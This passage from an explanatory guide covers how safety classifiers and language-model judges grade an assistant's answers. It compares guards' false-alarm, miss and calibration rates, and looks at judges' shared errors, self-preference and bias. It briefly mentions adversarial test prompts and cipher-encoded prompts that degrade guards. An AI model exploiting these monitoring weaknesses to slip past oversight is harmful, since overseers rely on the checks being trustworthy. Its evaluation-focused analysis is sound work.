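This flexibility doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of items fully right and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b got 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. This scoring is strict. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would get only 47% of items fully right. OpenAI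 also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reasoning takes time and computing power.

Alibaba's researchers tested the same ability with rules for an online marketplace, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard missed 36% of violations, but 99% of its flags were correct (its precision). In a second test, where the rules widened or narrowed an existing category, it missed only 5%, but its precision fell to 52%. Alibaba's own guard missed 16% in the first test and 11% in the second, with precision of 99% and 65%. Qwen3-32B, a general model, missed 9% and 4% when allowed to reason first, with about the same precision as Alibaba's guard. A specialised guard may therefore have no advantage over a capable general model for rules that a team writes itself.

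### Microsoft's evaluators and the defect rate

Microsoft's evaluators, part of its Foundry platform, are themselves language models working from written definitions, so they have much in common with judges. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* names GPT-4o as the model that labels the answers. For violence, self-harm, hate and sexual content, the evaluator gives a reason along with the 0–7 severity score. The definitions for two of them, in shortened form, are:

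| Severity | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1, very low | terms in an informational or non-violent context | terms in an informational or educational context |
| 2–3, low | fictional or real events, without graphic detail or glorification | the same |
| 4–5, medium | threats, blaming of victims, instructions for harming particular people | mockery of victims, encouragement, direct instructions for self-harm |
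| 6–7, high | praise of terrorism, extremely detailed gore | detailed instructions for suicide |

The scale combines how graphic a text is, what attitude it takes and whether someone could use it to cause injury. An answer that blames a victim of abuse and one that explains how to injure a particular person can both score 5, although a team might want to treat them differently.

Microsoft summarises a test with the defect rate, the share of answers whose severity is above the threshold:

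defect rate = answers above the threshold / all answers tested.

A defect rate means little without its threshold. Suppose the shop tests 500 answers, of which 460 score 0 or 1, 28 score 2 or 3, and 12 score 4 or more. At the default threshold of 3, the defect rate is 12/500, or 2.4%. If the shop lowers the threshold to 1, the rate for the same answers becomes 40/500, or 8%. Microsoft's *Evaluating content safety in your .NET AI applications* (2025) shows developers how to run the evaluators as automated software tests, and its sample code requires a violence score below 2.

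The test questions matter just as much. Microsoft can generate them by using a fine-tuned GPT-4o to try to provoke harmful answers from the application. The resulting defect rate shows how well the assistant resists such attacks, but doesn't estimate how many of the shop's ordinary customers would see something harmful.

Microsoft compared the evaluators with human labellers on 500 English texts for each category, counting exact matches, matches within one level and matches within two. In its transparency note, it describes the match rates as high for sexual content and self-harm and lower for violence and hate, but gives no figures. Even with a high match rate, a person and the evaluator could disagree on whether an answer passes. If the person scores an answer 5 and the evaluator scores it 3, they match within two levels, but at the default threshold the answer fails with the person's score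 and passes with the evaluator's.

Coverage is also narrower than the definitions suggest. Microsoft's definition of hateful and unfair content includes religion, sexual orientation and disability, but the transparency note says the measure currently covers only some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality. It lists religion, sexuality and disability as not covered.

### False alarms and misses on the same items

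*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guard models and general models on the same items, which suppliers' separate tests rarely allow. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, half harmful and half benign, and converted every label to "flag" or "do not flag". To check the conversion, Hu had two models from different companies relabel 150 of the items. Their agreement with the converted labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87.

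Hu's results for the guards leave out a dataset of moral judgments, which the guards weren't built to make. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the other six datasets. The last two apply those rates to 10,000 answers, 20 of them harmful, which is an invented but plausible mix for a shop.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Good answers flagged | Harmful answers caught, of 20 |
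|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 379 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 479 | 13 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 1,307 | 18 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 1,866 | 17 |
| Six general models, mean | 32.9% | 18.2% | 3,283 | 16 |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 rarely flag good answers but miss between a third and a half of the harmful ones, a tradeoff that could suit a live filter. WildGuard catches far more harmful answers but also flags far more good ones, which is easier to accept offline.

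Hu expresses the choice as a cost,

*R* = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of harmful content and λ is the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms. In the shop's traffic, moving from Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard adds about 830 false alarms and catches about five more harmful answers. The move pays off only if a miss is at least 175 times as costly as a false alarm. A homework helper for children might well accept that price, but a shoe shop probably wouldn't.

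The rates probably overstate the shop's false alarms, because several of the datasets contain benign items that resemble harmful ones. Most of the items are users' messages or standalone statements, and only one of the six datasets consists entirely of questions paired with a model's answers. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with the dataset of the same name, which may inflate their scores. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of what the broadest dataset counts as harmful.

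The average for general models is a poor guide to how any particular one performs. It covers six older open models, five of which have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all seven datasets, Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful ones. The more recent gpt-5.4-mini, which isn't part of the average, flagged 9.7% of benign items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

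Small changes to the prompt could also reverse a model's errors. The original prompt used the letter A for "flag" and B for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo 2 went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in the moral-judgment dataset to flagging 73% of the acceptable ones.

### Calibrated confidence

Many detectors report a confidence as well as a verdict, and teams use the confidence to decide which answers a person should read. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct.

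Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap. A program sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and weights each difference by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

Suppose a detector gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 65% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 60% in the second. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The 95% confidence verdicts contribute 0.09 of that, and a team is least likely to check them.

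Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared the calibration of 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the text and measures how well a language model can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is the assumption that makes the hidden words more predictable.

The table below also gives F1, which combines precision (*p*) and the share of harmful items caught (*c*) as 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*). F1 is 100% for a perfect detector. The last column shows how often each guard flagged harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

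| Guard | F1 | ECE | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 0.088 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 0.109 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 0.138 | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 0.095 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8% | 0.127 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 74.6% | 0.119 | 10.2% |

Qwen3Guard was among the better classifiers here but had the worst calibration of the six. The calibration ranking changes between tests, though. Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated than WildGuard in this comparison but clearly worse in Hu's, with an ECE of 0.155 against 0.092. Even within Lek and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3's ECE ranged from 0.025 on one set of answers to 0.266 on another, so a team can't assume a published ECE will hold on its own traffic.

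Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix with labelled examples. Temperature scaling converts the probability of "unsafe" to log-odds, divides by a constant *T* and converts back. With *T* = 5, a confidence of 99% becomes about 71%. Hu found that all six of his general models were overconfident. Correcting them took values of *T* between 2.7 and 9.0, and reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

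But this changes no verdicts, nor does it change how the answers rank by confidence, which determines whether human review helps. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma 2 was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo 2's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

### Answers, reasoning and evidence

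Many current models generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, traces and final answers. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four models, two of which had been edited to rarely refuse. Three larger models voted on whether each text was safe and quoted the words that supported their verdict. When none of the majority's quotations matched the text, people labelled it instead.

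The guards' average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning traces. A guard's headline score often comes from prompts, so it may overstate how well the guard performs on outputs. WildGuard, for instance, scored 86.4% on prompts and 69.9% on answers.

Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter guard did best on answers, with a miss rate of 10.6% and a false alarm rate of 14.8%. It may have had an advantage, because its developers had also used S-Eval, the source of the unsafe prompts, for training. Even this guard did poorly on answers to prompts encoded in a simple cipher, with an F1 of 35.2%.

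Guards that explain their verdicts were poor at identifying the evidence. Wu and colleagues compared the words that three families of guards cited with the words the annotating models had quoted. On final answers, the best overlap was 13.7%, where 100% is a perfect match. An engineer who reads only the explanation may therefore misunderstand what triggered the flag. The category label can also mislead, since even gpt-oss-safeguard, the best at naming a prompt's category, had an F1 of 62.3%.

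TRACE's results for ShieldGemma contradict Safety-Flag. In TRACE, ShieldGemma's false alarm rate is much higher than its miss rate, whereas Hu found few false alarms and many misses. ShieldGemma takes its safety policy from the prompt, so different wording could explain the discrepancy. Error rates apply to a model with a particular prompt and threshold, and a team that changes either should measure them again.

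### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence is in English. Hu used only English items, and Microsoft recommends its evaluators mainly for English text. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with exam questions in a chat setting. OpenAI says this test doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content.

Chinese seems to cause guards few problems, as 17 of the 18 tested in TRACE had a higher F1 on Chinese answers than on English ones. Results for other languages are more uneven. Alibaba's researchers found weaker performance in early tests on several language families, including Slavic, Uralic and Austronesian, and added training data in 25 languages. Their guard then averaged an F1 of 83.8% on two multilingual sets of answers, compared with 73.1% for WildGuard, 70.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 59.0% for Llama Guard 4.

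The developer ran these tests itself, and a detector with a good average over many languages could still fail in one of them. If the shop opened a branch in Poland, it would need labelled Polish answers to test its detector there.

### Three hard cases

A user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The assistant states the limit, lists the warning signs and gives the number of a poison helpline. On Microsoft's self-harm scale, this answer is educational content and should score 0 or 1, but a detector that reacts only to the subject would flag it.

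The closest evidence comes from tests on questions rather than answers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. For a medical assistant, though, the worse error is giving the wrong limit in the same helpful tone. Microsoft's self-harm definitions don't cover accuracy, so the correct and incorrect versions of the answer should get the same low score.

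A history lesson that quotes a slur raises a different problem, because it does contain the offensive word. As written, Microsoft's scale makes the right distinction: hateful terms in a neutral, informative context score 0 or 1, historically grounded accounts of a group's experiences score 2 or 3, and slurs aimed at a group score 4 or 5. The lesson should pass at the default threshold, but a school that lowered the threshold to 1 as a precaution could lose much of its teaching on discrimination.

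An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the guard sometimes confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing it, although some of its apparent false alarms were debatable because the benchmark had labelled some content safe that arguably deserved a flag. In Safety-Flag, Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged text in which a person described coming out to their parents as difficult but freeing. Lek and colleagues saw a similar reliance on isolated phrases when they revealed prompts to guards a tenth at a time. The guards' confidence often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as one suspicious fragment appeared.

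The third case is a refusal that repeats the request, such as "I can't help you make a weapon at home." This is the behaviour a safety team wants, but OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that a refusal "can still trigger a flag". The user's message can also contribute to the error. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the same answers as unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and answers, showed almost no increase.

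Refusals follow unsafe prompts, so this error is likely to be most common in adversarial tests. An assistant that correctly refused every attack could still have a substantial defect rate.

### What a team can adjust

Suppliers reply that no single setting could suit every product, and that teams can adapt the detector. Microsoft advises teams to change the threshold if some content is considered more sensitive in their field. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode. Alibaba and OpenAI let teams write their own rules.

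Moving the threshold can help a lot if the detector already ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Lek and colleagues measured ranking with AUPRC, roughly the average precision over all thresholds. On one set of answers, the smallest ShieldGemma ranked well, with an AUPRC of 91%, but its F1 was only 26% because the standard threshold of 0.5 was badly placed. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, Llama Guard 4 had an AUPRC of 56%, compared with 91% for a Qwen3Guard model a third of its size. Moving Llama Guard 4's threshold would not close that gap, because it scores too many harmless prompts above harmful ones.

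The best setting also depends on the data. In Alibaba's tests, switching the largest Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode raised its F1 from 73% to 87% on S-Eval's prompts but lowered it from 81% to 68% on a set from OpenAI. A team therefore needs labelled examples from its own product to choose between the modes, even with a ready-made detector.

New categories are harder to add. According to Microsoft's transparency note, customisation is limited and the service accepts no plug-ins, so the shop couldn't add a category for wrong return periods. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the shop could write a policy that sets the period at 30 days and treats any other figure as a violation. The model could then catch "60 days", but it would be acting as a model judge and, like a judge given the outdated policy page, would still pass (E).

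## Why a larger model is set to grade a smaller one

Any general language model can act as a judge, but teams often choose one that is larger than the model being graded.

### What goes into the prompt

A short judge prompt for the shop, with the rubric below the answer, could look like this:

> Grade one answer from a shop's assistant.
>
> Policy page: {page}
>
> Customer's question: {question}
>
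> Answer to grade: {answer}
>
> Fail the answer if it contradicts the policy page, doesn't address the question or is rude to the customer. If the page doesn't settle the question, choose "can't tell".
>
> First explain your decision in at most 50 words, quoting the sentence of the page that you relied on. Then write "pass", "fail" or "can't tell" on the last line.

A program fills in the curly brackets, sends the prompt to the judge and reads the last line of the output. If the answer is "60 days", the judge should quote the sentence about 30 days and fail the answer. If the program leaves out the policy page, the judge should return "can't tell", or it will have to guess if the prompt doesn't offer that option.

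*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a real example. A user wanted to know what people typically pay to build an upper storey onto their home, and an assistant replied that its documents didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, since it reads like proper caution. When the researchers added the documents, the same judge flagged the reply and quoted a price range per square foot from the first document.

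The judge doesn't need every document. In the same study, giving it only the most relevant 11% of the source text preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, while placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The shop should therefore give the judge the returns section of its website and leave out the rest.

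### One answer or two, a verdict or a scale

The shop's prompt grades a single answer. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Under a pairwise prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge must give a short explanation and then one of three letters. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, all of which can sway a verdict.

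Pairwise comparison suits a team choosing between two versions of its assistant. Comparing every pair of *k* versions takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so three versions need three and ten need 45. The winning answer can still be wrong, for example if one version answers "60 days", the other answers "90 days" and neither is correct. Live answers usually have no alternative to compare with, so monitoring relies on grading single answers.

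A single grade can be either pass/fail or a score on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their scale ratings varied between runs and bunched near the top. Scales can therefore be less informative than they look, and a rise in the shop's average from 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 might mean very little. With pass/fail grades, the team has to decide what counts as a bad answer and can then count misses and false alarms directly.

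The order of the verdict and explanation also matters, because a language model generates text piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. An explanation can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes first. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried both orders and found that putting the verdict first was slightly worse on average, especially for small models.

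### Where the method came from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of model judges. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-bench, and had six models answer them. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compared the same pairs. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed.

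GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as they agreed with each other. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time, but leaving out ties removes over a third of the votes. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the headline figure overstates how much a judge can help a team compare two similar versions. The voters also chose the answer they preferred, which isn't always the correct one.

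### What it costs

Judges became popular largely because they are cheaper than people, but a large judge is expensive compared with a small assistant. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Suppose the shop's small model costs one unit per answer and a larger model costs 15, whether it is answering or grading. For 10,000 answers:

| Arrangement | Cost in units |
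|---|---|
| Small model answers everything, no grading | 10,000 |
| Small model answers everything, larger model grades 5% | 17,500 |
| Larger model answers everything, no grading | 150,000 |
| Small model answers everything, larger model grades everything | 160,000 |

Grading every one of the smaller model's answers with the larger model would cost more than having the larger model answer every customer itself. Grading only a sample costs about an eighth as much as having the larger model answer everyone, and nobody has to wait for the grades. The exact ratio depends on the length of the texts, because a judge reads more than the assistant but may write less.

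If 200 of the 10,000 answers are bad, a random 5% sample will contain about ten of them. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the assistant fails, but it leaves about 190 bad answers unexamined.

### The argument for a larger judge

The savings are worthwhile only if the grades are right. The case for trusting them has three premises:

1. Grading an answer is easier than producing one.
2. A larger model grades better than a smaller one.
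3. The larger model doesn't share the smaller one's mistakes.

Grading is too hard to leave to the small model, even at a fifteenth of the price. If the small model wrongly answers "60 days", it may well approve that answer when grading it. A judge that makes different mistakes avoids this problem, but it must also be reliable. Otherwise, the team can't tell which is wrong when the judge and the assistant disagree.

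### Grading a question the judge can't answer

Grading "60 days" against the policy page is easy, but checking a calculation without an answer key may require redoing the whole calculation. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge candidate answers to ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

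Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, though GPT-4 often repeated the exact mistake in the answer it was grading. The researchers then had it solve each problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the candidate answers, and gave it that solution as a reference, which reduced the failures to three.

A judge can only produce a useful reference for a question it can answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well models grade answers to questions they can't answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Three analysts used an expert-written solution to label each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the cases without a clear consensus. Five of the six models then graded the answers. These models had also answered the questions,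 so the researchers could see how well each one graded answers to the questions it had got wrong.

The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa:

| Reference in the prompt | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
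| Human-written answer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Kappa isn't an average of its parts, so the figure for all questions can be higher than both of the others. GPT-4o was a poor grader on the questions it had got wrong, and giving it its own answer as a reference barely helped. With a human-written reference answer, it graded those questions about as well as the rest. A team that tests its judge mainly on easy questions could well miss this weakness.

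The references help because they are correct, whether or not a person wrote them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, a difference that was not statistically significant. With deliberately falsified references it was 0.21, much worse than the 0.46 with no reference. So a large model can draft the references if someone checks them. The check is necessary because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that Krumdick and colleagues examined in MT-bench were wrong or inconsistent.

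A team with a reference answer could instead use embedding similarity to compare it with the model's answer, which takes much less compute. Krumdick and colleagues tried this on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, choosing whichever was closer to the reference. The best embedding model had a kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the worst judge and 0.87 for the best.

Later work supports the finding that judges need references. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts. In a subset that the researchers compared with human labels, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to those labels.

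However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. If the shop had an unusual return period, such as 11 days, a judge might fail to apply it consistently. Krumdick and colleagues also saw a few cases in which a judge rightly overruled its reference, recognising that it had been falsified and grading the answer correctly.

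A single reference can also be too narrow for a task with many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had judges check news summaries against the original articles. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article. References helped on questions with only one right answer, such as the length of the return period.

### How much a larger judge helps

Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general models as judges, ranging from models with well under a billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, along with commercial models such as GPT-4o. The judges worked on 534 items in eight sets, all labelled by one person. Six sets covered unwanted output, such as harmful advice, personal information or text that could damage a brand. In one of the other two, the judges decided whether two statements meant the same thing, and in the other, whether an answer was true according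 to a reference.

The smallest models often failed to produce output that a program could read, so the researchers dropped seven models. Of the remaining models with up to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5 7B reached the minimum average F1 of 0.85 set for small models. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.96, and several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also agreed closely with the labels.

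Size wasn't decisive, however. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters missed the cut-off of 0.90 for larger models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best prompt also depended on the model:

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Short instruction, verdict before explanation | slightly worse than the reverse order |
| Short instruction, explanation before verdict | among the best for smaller models |
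| Numbered list of detailed rules | among the best for smaller models |
| Detailed rules and two graded examples | best for the larger models, including GPT-4o |
| Judge writes its own answer first, then compares | worse and less consistent |

Larger models benefited from the extra guidance, but most smaller ones didn't. Writing an answer first had helped GPT-4 with maths in 2023 but didn't help here, perhaps because most of these tasks required no calculation. Asking a model to review its own verdict made nearly every combination worse, although GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.01.

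The larger judges also gave better reasons. The researchers rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's explanations as high quality, compared with 80–86% of Qwen2.5 7B's. The quality of an explanation matters when an engineer uses it to find the fault. But this evidence is mainly about recognising unwanted content, comes from models that are now old, and doesn't show that a larger judge is better at checking facts.

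In a test by Kumar and colleagues, giving judges the source documents improved their accuracy far more than using a more capable model. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed. Guessing scores 0.5. On claims that people had checked against documents, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. For the shop, adding the policy page to the prompt would probably help more than upgrading the judge.

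Good references and rubrics can also make up for a smaller judge. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. In *PRBench* (2025), judges decided whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in rubrics written by experts. OpenAI's small o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 0.605, while two experts had a kappa of 0.589 with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower, at 0.535, so a team can't assume that any small model will do.

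A larger judge may still help with finer distinctions. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and two model judges graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. The judges had the right answer in their prompt. On a strict measure of agreement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people on 68.7% of answers and Llama 3.1 8B on 54.2%. On a looser measure that also gave credit for "incomplete", both scored about 84%. The larger model's advantage seems to have been in telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

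### Shared mistakes and favouritism

A judge without a source or reference has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same falsehood as the graded model, it will pass the wrong answer.

Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a larger model would get 100 of the same 1,000 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the larger model would be wrong on 10% of the small model's 200 errors, or 20 questions. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the overlap might be 60. As a judge, the larger model could then miss up to 60 of the small model's errors instead of up to 20, even though its accuracy is 90% in both cases.

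Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of overlap. They start from an existing statistic called error consistency, *k*, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and the chance agreement, *c*ₑ, is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example with 60 shared errors, both models are right on another 760 questions, so *c*ₒ is 0.82. The chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. This gives a *k* of 0.31, compared with 0 for independent errors.

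The researchers' own version also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The second change matters for judging. If the assistant wrongly says "60 days" and the judge's training points to 90, which is also wrong, the judge will probably flag the answer, but for the wrong reason.

Nine model judges, working without an answer key, graded free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation remained positive for all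 nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65.

In one case that closely resembles the usual arrangement in a product, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the weaker of two models higher. It judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, because they could not make a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability.

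Judges may also favour text they wrote. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers had too little data to settle the question. Krumdick and colleagues had correctness labels, which make it easier to distinguish favouritism from real quality. On average, their judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and smaller with a human-written reference.

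*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links a judge's preference for its own outputs to how familiar the text is to it. If familiarity is the cause, the preference could extend to any model that has learned to write like the judge. Teams often improve a small model by training it on a larger model's answers, and may then use the larger model to grade it. The resulting bias is called preference leakage, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists it among the recurring problems with judges.

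Zheng and colleagues' experiments suggest how this might happen. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' dialogues with ChatGPT. GPT-4's average score for the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The researchers concluded that a small amount of training can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. People would probably have preferred the new version too, since the original LLaMA wasn't trained for conversation, so the result doesn't prove bias.

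Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most direct forms of favouritism, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern across model families.

### Tasks that fit the argument

All three premises are most plausible when the prompt includes something reliable for the judge to compare the answer with. If it includes the policy page, a factual error common to both models should matter much less. A larger model may also handle a long page full of exceptions better. Rudeness and irrelevance are also good candidates for this kind of grading, since the judge can detect them in the answer itself.

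Judges have also come close to expert agreement on some technical questions. In *QuArch* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the expert consensus on 89.4% of 925 answers about computer architecture, and the experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge matched human raters on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes, and in most of the disagreements, the judge had marked an acceptable answer wrong.

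Legal writing is harder to grade because the grader has to weigh an argument, not just look up a rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a model's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee. The three models that took the exam scored only 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the committee expected more than 90%. Models at that level lack some of the knowledge a grader would need.

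Medicine includes both kinds of task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. It also warns that judges may fail in the same ways as the models they grade.

### When no larger judge exists

A team whose product already runs on one of the strongest models can't choose a much better judge. The questions its assistant gets wrong are likely to be hard for any available judge too, and Krumdick and colleagues' judges performed worst on such questions when they had no reference answer.

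A top model from a rival company may be less independent than it seems. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges repeated another judge's wrong verdicts on medical answers about twice as often as chance would predict.

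The team can still give the judge information that the graded model didn't have. In *PRBench*, expert-written criteria made it possible for o4-mini to grade answers from the stronger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, gives three judges from different developers the case, a reference solution and the essay to be graded. The judges compare the essay with the solution section by section. They may give credit for a different argument only if it is legally sound, and to decide that they must again rely on their own legal knowledge.

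*GPBam* also tests the judges on three texts of known quality: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the solution to a different case a good mark is rewarding prose that sounds legal. The shop could test its judge similarly by having it grade the exact wording of the policy page and then an answer meant for another customer.

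## What sways a judge's score besides quality

Suppose the shop's assistant tells one customer "You can return the shoes within 30 days" and gives another the same sentence under a bold heading. Both answers are equally correct, so a judge should give them the same score. If it regularly scores the one with the heading higher, it is biased. Researchers test for bias by changing one feature that shouldn't matter, keeping the quality the same, and checking whether the score changes.

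Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error. A judge that rejects 7 until someone adds an impressive citation to it is biased. Their test set, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The researchers then give the worse answer an irrelevant advantage, such as extra length, and count the verdicts that change:

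bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong / verdicts that were correct before the change.

If a judge gets 400 pairs right and 40 of those verdicts become wrong, the rate is 10%.

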